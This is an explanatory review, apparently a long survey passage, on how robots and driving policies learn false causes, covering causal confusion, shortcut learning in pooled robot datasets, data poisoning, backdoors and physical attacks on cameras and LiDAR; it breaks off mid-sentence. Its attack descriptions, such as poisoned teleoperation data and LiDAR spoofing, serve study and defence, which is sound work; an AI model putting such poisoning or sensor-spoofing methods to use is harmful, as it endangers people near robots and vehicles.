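# How manipulated sensors and environments can teach embodied AI systems false causes and effects

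## How embodied agents learn cause and effect, and where an attacker can interfere

Embodied AI systems are machines, such as robot arms, delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars, that sense and act in a physical or simulated world. Many of them learn at least part of their behaviour from recordings of people doing a task or from the results of their own actions. Some of what they learn concerns cause and effect. A robot arm that handles cups must learn, in some form, that closing the gripper holds a cup and that pushing a cup moves it. In causal mis-learning, a system learns to treat one thing as the cause of another when it is not.

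A robot can learn false causes and effects by accident, or because of an attacker who controls part of what it senses, part of the place where it trains, or some of the records engineers train it on. Research on the subject draws on two fields that developed separately. It takes its definition of cause from causal inference, and its terms for describing attackers and what they can tamper with from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems.

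### Seeing and doing

Suppose a robot works beside a gate. A timer that the robot cannot see opens the gate in 50 of 100 trials. A lamp stands next to the gate but has no connection to it. An attacker who knows the timer's schedule lights the lamp in 45 of the 50 trials in which the gate opens and in 5 of the 50 in which it stays shut. The robot only watches. It sees the lamp on in 50 trials, and the gate opens in 45 of them, so P(open | lamp) = 45/50 = 0.9. With the lamp off, the gate opens in 5 of 50 trials, so P(open | no lamp) = 0.1.

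The bar in P(open | lamp) means "given that", so this is the chance that the gate opens in trials where the lamp happened to be on. P(open | do(lamp)) is the chance that the gate opens when the robot lights the lamp itself, whatever the timer is doing. The lamp doesn't affect the gate, so this chance is 0.5, the same as with the lamp off. Setting a variable by one's own action is an intervention. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call observing "seeing" and intervening "doing". These are the lower two levels of a three-level hierarchy. The third level, "imagining", covers questions about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

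*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and so about the rain, which also makes the pavement slippery, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. A causal graph shows these relationships with an arrow from each cause to its effect. When an agent intervenes to set a variable, every arrow pointing into that variable is deleted and the rest stay in place.

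The same deletion accounts for the numbers at the gate. The graph has one arrow from the timer to the gate and another from the timer to the lamp, which runs through the attacker. The probability of any combination of the three is then a product:

P(timer, lamp, gate) = P(timer) × P(lamp | timer) × P(gate | timer)

An intervention on the lamp removes the middle factor. Summing over the two states of the timer, "open" and "shut", gives

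P(open | lamp) = 1 × P(timer open | lamp) + 0 × P(timer shut | lamp) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

P(open | do(lamp)) = 1 × P(timer open) + 0 × P(timer shut) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The timer controls the gate in both lines. The lines differ only in the weights on the timer's states, because the lamp is evidence about the timer when the attacker lights it but not when the robot does.

The timer is now a confounder, a factor that influences two variables and so makes them move together though neither causes the other. The attacker made it one. Before the attack, the timer was just as hidden but had no influence on the lamp, and seeing and doing both gave 0.5. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that an agent with a partial view of the world may be uncertain about the world's state without being wrong about what its actions cause, and that the distributions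 for seeing and doing differ when a hidden factor also affects the recorded actions.

Confounding can also reverse an apparent effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic in which a physician gives treatment 1 to the younger four fifths of the patients and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. Younger patients recover more often, but treatment 0 is the better treatment. Suppose 40 per cent of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and 20 per cent if everyone received treatment 1. The physician's records could still show that 25 per cent of the patients on treatment 1 recovered and none of those on treatment 0 did. A learner that mistakes these recovery rates for the effects of the treatments will choose the worse one, and more records of the same kind will only make it more confident in that choice.

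### Where causal knowledge sits in a learning robot

Robots store what they have learned in different ways, and this determines what mis-learning looks like from outside. The simplest case is a system that keeps an explicit causal graph. It runs a causal discovery algorithm, a program that takes a table of records and returns a graph, and uses the graph to plan. From the watched trials, the algorithm would find a strong link between lamp and gate. Because the lamp comes on first and the timer is missing from the table, it might well draw a false arrow from lamp to gate, which an engineer could see by opening the file.

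Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, usually leaves no such file. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes a repeated cycle in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a reward and observes the next state. The agent aims to maximize its expected long-run reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. The transition kernel, which is part of the environment, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent may or may not estimate this kernel. Many reinforcement learners estimate only how much future reward each action brings. If a robot of this type learned the false relation, it would store it as a high value for the action "light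 the lamp", with no statement about gates.

An agent that explores acts on its environment as well as observing it, which gives it some protection against confounders. It loses that protection when it learns from records of someone else's decisions, as robots often do because physical trials are slow and costly.

Other systems learn the transitions themselves. A robot can use a learned world model, which predicts what will follow from an action, for planning or for generating training data. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write it as a function W that takes the current state and a sequence of planned actions and returns a sequence of predicted states. The planner tries several action sequences on W, scores the predicted futures and carries out the sequence with the best score. In the gate example, a model that had learned the false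 relation would predict that the gate swings open after the action "light the lamp". An engineer can test for this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the lamp lit, keeping everything else the same.

These transition estimates can differ greatly depending on whether the agent watches or acts. In a toy example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a stockroom manager decides each day whether to reorder. An unrecorded operating error, which occurs on nine days in ten, affects both the decision and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, an empty stockroom with no new order is full the next day with probability 0.1. When the agent itself decides not to order, the probability is 0.82. The probabilities differ because the manager decides not to restock an empty stockroom only on days without the error, while the agent's choice is unrelated to the error. A world model that learned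 only from the records would predict 0.1, even though nobody had tampered with anything. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider deliberate tampering and warn that poisoned driving records "may teach false causal rules", such as that a hazardous lane change carries little penalty.

Behaviour cloning uses neither rewards nor predictions. It trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this as learning a mapping from each observation to the action the expert took. Suppose a human operator hears the timer click and drives the robot forward just before the gate opens. The recording contains camera images but no sound. In the images, the lamp is on in 45 of the 50 trials in which the operator drives and in 5 of the 50 in which the operator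 waits, so the cloned policy drives when the lamp is on. The policy need not represent the gate at all. It relies on a feature that accompanies the right action but does not cause it, a fault known as causal confusion. While the attacker keeps working the lamp as before, the robot passes the gate in 45 of every 50 attempts and hits it in 5, whereas the operator never hit it. Once the lamp goes on and off independently of the timer, the robot hits the gate in half of its attempts. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude more generally that copying an expert who perceives more than the learner does not guarantee the expert's results.

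The largest current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies 96 robots that share one VLA, which receives images, joint measurements and an instruction and returns a short sequence of future actions at once. Engineers typically train a VLA on large collections of demonstrations first and may then refine it by reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a VLA contains an implicit world model, meaning beliefs about objects and their behaviour that no separate module exposes. More cautiously, one could say that it contains associations between images and movements, some of which happen to match real causes and effects. It is rarely possible to tell which reading is right from the VLA's actions alone, because a robot that believes a lamp opens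 a gate moves in the same way as one that only drives at lit lamps.

### Four ways to mislead a learner

In a planted correlation such as the lamp trick, the attacker makes a harmless feature appear together with an outcome in the training data without changing what causes the outcome. The robot can counter this by running an experiment. If it flips a coin before each of 100 new trials and sets the lamp accordingly, the attacker can no longer match the lamp to the timer.

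Two other attacks still work against that experiment. In one, the attacker runs a wire from the lamp to the gate, overriding the timer so that the gate opens in 90 per cent of trials with the lamp on and 10 per cent of those with it off. The attacker removes the wire when training ends. In the other, the attacker leaves the gate and timer alone and falsifies the gate sensor's readings. The table gives the expected results when the coin lights the lamp in 50 trials and leaves it off in 50.

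| Attack | Robot records "open", lamp on | Robot records "open", lamp off | Chance the gate opens after training, lamp on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted correlation | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.5 |
| Altered mechanism (the wire) | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.5 |
| False reading (the sensor) | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.5 |

If the correlation was planted, the gap of 0.8 that the robot saw while watching drops to about zero when the robot switches the lamp by coin flip. Chance would still leave some difference between the two halves, typically about 0.1 with this number of trials, which is far too little to hide the drop. The switching must be random because if the robot followed its own schedule and that schedule happened to match the timer, the lamp and timer would still move together. The robot must also really control the lamp. A robot that learns only from recordings can't run this experiment,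 so it can't use it to rule out the planted correlation.

With the wire, the attacker alters a mechanism, changing how the training world responds to actions so that it differs from the deployment world. The robot makes no error of inference, because the lamp does open the gate during training. P(open | do(lamp)) is 0.9 there, and the coin-flip experiment measures it correctly. In deployment, the probability is 0.5. More training trials make the estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 0.5. Simulators are well suited to this attack because anyone who can edit a simulator's physics can add any number of such mechanisms.

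With false readings, the attacker changes what the sensors report but not the world itself. The coin leaves the gate open in about 25 of the 50 trials with the lamp on. To reach 45 reports of "open", the attacker must change 20 readings from "shut" to "open". The attacker must also change 20 readings from "open" to "shut" in the trials with the lamp off, which makes 40 false readings in 100 trials. The robot again measures something real, the lamp's effect on the sensor's output, but mistakes it for the lamp's effect on the gate. A second, independent source of information would expose the false readings immediately. For example, the robot could push against the gate. Pushing would not reveal the wire, because in training the gate really is open.

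The last of the four, selective omission, adds nothing false: the attacker removes true records so that those left suggest a false relation.

The harm a false belief does depends on how the robot acts on it. Suppose the robot must set off before the gate moves, and that it gains 1 point for a passage, loses 3 for a collision and gets nothing for waiting. A robot that has learned the figure of 0.9 lights the lamp and expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points for setting off, so it goes. In deployment the true expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point. Waiting would have been best, so the robot's regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for the true environment, is 1 point per trial. If the attacker wanted the robot to set off, the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacked system does what the attacker wanted, is 100 per cent. Studies define success differently,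 so their rates are seldom comparable. Regret and attack success rate both measure behaviour, so a policy that had learned to set off after lighting the lamp, without predicting what the gate would do, would score the same on both. To establish that a robot holds a false causal belief, an experimenter has to examine its graph or its predictions, or vary the lamp separately from everything that usually goes with it.

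### Attacks on a trained system and attacks on learning

All four methods corrupt what a robot learns. Much of the security literature instead covers attacks that fool a robot after it has finished learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, divides attacks by stage. An evasion attack alters a deployed model's inputs so that it makes a wrong prediction. A poisoning attack happens during training and alters the data, labels, model parameters or learning algorithm's code.

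In an evasion attack at the gate, for example, the robot has trained on honest data and knows that the lamp is irrelevant. The attacker makes the gate sensor report "open" for a few seconds, and the robot drives into the shut gate. Once the attack ends, the robot is as competent as before. In a poisoning attack, the robot trains on the falsified readings. It may then light the lamp and drive long after the attacker has gone, even with every sensor working. Whether falsifying the gate sensor counts as evasion or poisoning therefore depends only on whether anyone trains on the resulting data.

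A backdoor is trained-in behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. For example, a robot might handle gates well until it sees a blue lamp, then accelerate. The attacker needs access to the training process to install the behaviour and to the scene during deployment to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data. A backdoor need not involve a false belief about causes, since the robot may have learned only to accelerate when it sees the lamp.

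Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. The NIST taxonomy also includes knowledge of the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. White-box results describe a worst case, so they are useful for testing defences but are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed in practice.

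Liu, Guo and colleagues trace attacks through the robot's control loop. The robot uses instructions, memory and sensor data to estimate the state of the world, then reasons, plans and acts, and its sensors read the changed world. The researchers classify each attack by the earliest point at which the attacker directly corrupts something, and record later effects separately. If a robot correctly reads a malicious sign and obeys it, the attack came through the environment. If the attacker distorted the camera's pixels, the attack came through the sensor, even if the outcome is the same. Backdoors count as attacks on the supply chain of data and models, wherever the trigger later appears. Most of the 58 attack records in the survey, which runs up to August 2026, concern perception and the interface through which models issue actions. Long-term memory and the integrity of the robot's world state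 have been studied much less. The researchers caution that these counts measure researchers' attention and are a poor guide to danger.

An attacker can enter indirectly through the supply chain. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a company that sells teleoperation data, which are recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The seller hides altered transition dynamics in recordings that look safe. A policy trained directly on the recordings works well, so ordinary checks find no fault. The harm appears only after a customer builds a world model from the recordings and uses it to generate more training data. The seller never accesses the customer's computers. For this reason, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning as more realistic than model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the learned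 parameters directly.

When robots keep learning after deployment, an attack that fools a robot once can also corrupt what it learns. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe how an attack changes what happens on one occasion, the robot logs the outcome as ordinary experience, and the next update of its policy, world model or memory incorporates it. In an older example, operators of industrial plants use learned detectors to spot attacks on control systems, and they often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them as normal and misses the real attack later.

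Robot fleets now retrain the same way. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one VLA. A central learner updated it by reinforcement learning from the robots' own runs and occasional human corrections, then sent it back to the robots. The average success rate over eight tasks reached 95 per cent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used successful runs from as many as 96 robots as examples to imitate, and success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Both studies aimed to improve performance, so what an attacker could do with such a system has to be inferred from its design.

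How an attacker can interfere depends largely on who or what decides whether a run succeeded. In the 96-robot study, human operators labelled each run as a success or a failure, so a false reading from a robot's own sensor would not have turned a failure into a success. Their labels would not protect against a planted correlation, such as a lamp that is on during successful runs, because the lamp enters the training set with the rest of the image. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that self-improvement of this kind has worked best where robots can easily detect success and label their own experience, as in grasping, where a robot can tell whether it is holding the object. An attacker who falsifies that signal could make the robot label its failures as successes.

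Unfalsified data will usually outweigh a brief attack on one robot. If a tenth of the trials in a retraining set come from the gate with the falsified sensor and the lamp is irrelevant in the rest, the pooled records give a probability of 0.54 for "open" with the lamp on and 0.46 with it off. That gap is 0.08, compared with 0.8 in the attacked trials alone. The gap grows in proportion to the attacked share if every record counts equally, but in the 96-robot study some records counted more than others. For each failure, the training method found the ten successful runs that most resembled the moments before it and sampled the matching passages more often. An attacker who could make robots fail in front of a lamp might therefore increase the weight of successful runs that included a lamp.

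## Robots that learn the wrong cause without an attacker

A policy can come to rely on a cue like the lamp at the gate even when nobody has tampered with the recordings. De Haan and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a thought experiment. Two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Because the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, the first network can predict the driver's actions very well from the light alone. On the road, that network brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the network brakes, so it never starts braking. The second network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives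 well.

The usual check would miss this fault. Engineers hold back some recordings and test how well the network predicts the actions in them, but a human is driving in those recordings too, so the light still predicts the actions very well. It stops being a good predictor when the network takes over. The light and the driver's next action are correlated because both are influenced by what happened a moment earlier, including the driver's last action. Someone who switched the light on and off by hand would find that it had no effect on the driver.

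### More information, worse results

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper) and playing three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). They gave some policies the expert's previous action as an extra input, either as a number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. Other policies got random noise instead of the number, or the unaltered screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings held back from training. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other policies did but played worse.

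They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and others, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-back recordings better than one that didn't see it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30.

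The researchers' remedy starts by describing each observation as a list of n separate factors. Each factor either causes the expert's action or does not, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, or about a billion for the 30 factors they used in Pong. They train a single network to learn a policy for every graph. At each training step, they pick a random set of factors, set the rest to zero, and train the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining factors and a list of which ones were kept.

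The recordings cannot show which graph is right, so the next stage gathers new information. In one version, the robot tries out policies for different graphs, and a linear regression estimates how much each factor adds to the total reward. The search then favours graphs that include the factors with higher estimates. In the other version, the researchers find the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and score each graph by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

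On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions identified the true causes. Trying out policies took only tens of episodes and earned rewards close to those of policies that had never seen the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a rival method, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, trying out policies removed the handicap in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but asking the expert didn't help. The method also depends on having each factor listed separately. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each number combined causes with the irrelevant cue, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

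De Haan and colleagues also checked whether a causal discovery algorithm could have found the causes of the expert's actions from the recordings alone. In MountainCar, each of the three inputs shared between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action. Once the previous state and action were known, none shared more than 0.03 bits, so the algorithm would have found that none of the inputs caused the action. This happens whenever the past fully determines the present state, as it often does in robotics, because the present state then adds no information.

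Trial runs reveal a false cue only if the cue fails during them. If an attacker kept operating the lamp at the gate while the robot tested its candidate policies, a policy that relied on the lamp would score highly.

### Cars that stay stopped and policies that repeat themselves

The previous action was added artificially in those tests, but driving policies can pick up similar cues from ordinary inputs. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on recordings of a programmed driver in a simulated town. The policies received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. A stopped car, for instance at a red light, is nearly always still stopped in the next frame, so the policies learned to link low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. The researchers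 call this the inertia problem.

The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The more data they used, the larger the share of runs that failed because the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In most scenarios, the policies trained on 10 hours performed best. Most driving consists of a few simple situations, so extra hours add few of the rare moments that would correct the false link. Also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image raised its success rate in an unfamiliar town and weather from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, but only from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic.

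Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a more general form, the copycat problem. Suppose a 100-frame recording shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action would be wrong only in the frame where the driver switches from brake to throttle. It would be about 99 per cent accurate on the recording, but on the road it would never move. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its observations. Two consecutive images are often enough to infer that action.

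To test for copying, they cloned experts in six simulated movement tasks, giving each clone the joint positions from the last two time steps. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. In Hopper, the network's prediction error was about an eighth as large for the clone as for the expert. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the worse it tended to perform. A two-legged walker fell because one knee kept repeating its last movement, and some cheetahs never started to run.

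Even so, the second time step improved the reward in five of the six tasks, so a policy can benefit from extra information and still be a copycat. In the walking task, the reward rose from 363 to 592, compared with the expert's 2,428. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion as different names for the same fault.

### Is it a causal error?

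In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal explanation. They argue that a confounder misleads a learner only if observing a variable and intervening on it give different probabilities for the outcome. De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the policy in those tests could observe all the relevant variables. Behaviour cloning would therefore recover the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's policy. In the braking example, such data would include enough frames in which a pedestrian has appeared, the light is still off and the driver brakes.

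They blame feedback, because the policy's actions affect what it observes next. A small mistake takes it into situations that are rare in the recordings, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose the policy chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the recorded situations and then drives for T steps. If its mistakes did not lead to others, it would make about Tε of them. When they do, the upper bound is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 0.1 mistakes per run in the first case and at most 10 in the second.

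How hard this is to fix depends on the data and the network. If the network can represent the expert's policy, more data is enough. Spencer and colleagues show that if it cannot, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach, the old recordings and a simulator are enough to keep the error proportional to Tε. If the learner reaches situations the expert never visited, someone has to ask the expert again. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, and concluded that these were too easy to reproduce the failures seen in real driving.

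They accept that a truly hidden confounder would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers such confounders common in practice because experts often know things that nobody records. The silent recordings of the operator at the gate are an example. A thousand times as many trials would leave the lamp just as closely correlated with the operator's driving.

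Some of the experiments also fall between the two positions. Wen and colleagues trained their experts with full information, then hid velocities and external forces from the policies that imitated them. Codevilla and colleagues used a programmed driver that knew the exact position of every vehicle, while the policy that imitated it had only a single image. The argument that everything was observed therefore fits these experiments less well than it fits the tests by de Haan and colleagues.

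*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that does not depend on a lack of data. The robots in the study keep a fixed base policy and learn small corrections when an operator takes over. A correction module learns the difference between the operator's action and the base policy's. Guo and colleagues prove that if the module also receives the base policy's action as an input, learning the correction is mathematically equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because the module can cancel the base action. They call this causal confusion, although the proof shows only that the two problems are equivalent. They avoid it by withholding the base action from the module.

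For someone defending a robot, whether the data contains the missing information matters more than what the problem is called. More varied recordings can correct the policy if the information is there, but not if an attacker has tied a cue to something the recordings leave out.

### False cues from combined datasets

Large robot policies learn from recordings pooled from many laboratories, which creates false cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million robot recordings. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went to pick up a can of coke instead. The spoon and coke tasks came from different parts of the collection.

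The researchers examined 27 of OXE's sub-datasets. Images and instructions within each one varied far less than in the datasets used to train vision and language models, and images from different sub-datasets hardly overlapped. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. Some sub-datasets also contained accidental cues. In one from a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity changed the background at the same times as the task.

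To explain how this misleads a policy, Xing and colleagues separate the factors that matter to a task, u, such as the instruction and the object's position, from those that do not, v, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no instructions or viewpoints in common, and that u and v are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to, and that narrows down the instruction. The researchers measure the link with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if u and v are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

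2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. The mutual information I(u, v) is exactly one bit, which identifies the sub-dataset. If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the link between u and v is perfect. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third.

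According to a second result, the link weakens as the sub-datasets share more viewpoints and instructions, and disappears when they share all of them. This holds only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose a lamp is on in 90 per cent of one sub-dataset and 10 per cent of the other, and the robot drives forward in the same proportions, independently of the lamp within each. Both sub-datasets contain every combination, but in the pooled data the robot drives forward in 82 per cent of the records with the lamp on and 18 per cent of those with it off. Checking that every combination occurs therefore does not rule out a false cue.

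Xing and colleagues also use a simple linear model to study why policies tend to pick up the viewpoint and not the instruction. In this model, the first training steps change the weight on each factor in proportion to how strongly that factor varies with the action. If the gap between the sub-datasets' viewpoints becomes t times larger, the change in the viewpoint's weight also becomes about t times larger. In OXE, the sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions.

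The researchers tested the theory on a simulated arm. They paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then swapped the pairs. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller differences between them generally reduced reliance on the viewpoint in all three policies tested. The kind of variety also mattered. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on swapped pairs fell to zero.

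In a test on a real robot arm, they fine-tuned π0, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets. They used 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag there, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

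| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag's task filmed by one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| Same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Same, plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the robot still had no demonstration of either bag's task from the other camera. There were few trials, but the differences were large.

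### Policies that barely need the instruction

If the scene almost always reveals the task, a policy can ignore its instructions and perform almost as well. *APT* (2026) shows that if the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that uses only images has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses both. *LangForce* (2026) reports a small difference in success rates on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 44.6 per cent for a model trained without any instructions and 47.8 per cent for one that had them.

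The outcome depends on the model as well as the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the viewpoint test on seven VLAs, all fine-tuned on the same two tasks. The π0 and π0.5 models often did the task that matched the viewpoint. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. When the researchers replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA with others, reliance on the viewpoint generally increased. Even the replacement with the best general benchmark scores produced a policy that often followed the viewpoint. The researchers also blocked parts of the networks and found that the image pushes the planned action towards the false cue in the early layers. In some models, later layers use the instruction to correct this.

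SmolVLA's resistance did not extend to other cues. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on familiar scenes but asked for a different object. SmolVLA and two others reached where the scene's original task would have sent them. The three π models responded to the new instruction, but mostly by reaching where the named object had been in training. When the researchers kept the instruction and swapped the object's position with another's, five of the six models reached almost exclusively for the old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

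Inside π0.5, the part of the network that processes the object's name did focus on the object's new position. Zhang and colleagues then blocked each of two routes by which the instruction can affect the arm. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64. The model had therefore learned both a correct link, from the object's position to the movement, and a false one, from the object's name to a remembered place, and the false link usually determined the movement. In the original scenes both links led to the same spot, so a test there would not have revealed the conflict. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in those scenes.

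### From accidental cues to chosen ones

These failures occur in simple control tasks, driving and the largest robot policies, so an attacker would be exploiting a common weakness. They do not show that an attacker could decide which false cause a policy learns. Nobody chose the cues in OXE or in the driving recordings, and the resulting behavior can depend on chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained two driving policies that differed only in random seed. One was prone to hitting the car in front, and the other tended to stop for no reason.

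In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the cue, either a symbol on a game screen or a camera position, and many of the policies learned it. But the researchers controlled every demonstration and did not need to hide what they were doing. When an attacker supplies only part of the data, as in the experiments on deliberately planted cues, the planted cue has to compete with any accidental cues in the rest.

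## Physical attacks on sensors and scenes

Outside a simulator, an attacker who wants to falsify a robot's experience has to change what its sensors receive. Security researchers have done this to cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning receivers and the inertial sensors that measure a machine's motion. They have also misled agents whose sensors were working correctly, by altering objects in the scene or by moving in unusual ways. In nearly all of these experiments, the victim had finished learning before the attack began, so the results show how far an attacker can control a machine's inputs but not what the machine would learn from them.

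### Cameras

A camera records whatever light reaches it, so an attacker can alter its images without touching the camera, by printing a pattern on an object or projecting one onto it. The pattern is usually an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested adversarial examples on policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms to play four Atari games. The researchers altered the images that the policies received after training. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable, though those from two of the algorithms were more resistant. An altered image designed for one policy also interfered with others trained for the same game.

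Unlike an edit made directly to an image, a printed pattern has to work from changing distances and angles, and it has to mislead a whole car, not just one neural network. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial cars. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 test combinations, a success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with the 51.6 per cent reported earlier. Nobody retrained the cars on the results.

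One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. A patch meant to hide a stop sign must then work every time the car tries to detect the sign. If the patch has a 95 per cent chance of working on each of 20 independent attempts, the sign stays hidden throughout in only about 36 per cent of approaches (0.95²⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough.

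*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies printed patterns that look harmless to people but that recognition systems mistake for real signs. Projectors give an attacker more flexibility than print. *Banshee* (2026) compares attacks on camera software that tracks a moving target, including a projector attack that adapts while it is running. None of the three printed-patch attacks in the comparison can do this.

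### LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo received after time Δt comes from distance d = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds means about 15 metres. An attacker can overwrite the genuine echoes with stronger laser pulses. To create a ghost object, the attacker must know where the sensor is scanning and time each pulse to match the chosen distance. Hiding a real object can be simpler, because pulses fired at a very high rate can overwrite its echoes without this timing.

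Until recently, researchers had shown LiDAR spoofing only on sensors that were still or moving slowly, and from at most 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a LiDAR on the roof of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. On a private road, a roadside device tracked the sensor by the infrared light the sensor emitted and tried to erase a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds and checked whether a trained detector, which stayed fixed throughout, still found the pedestrian.

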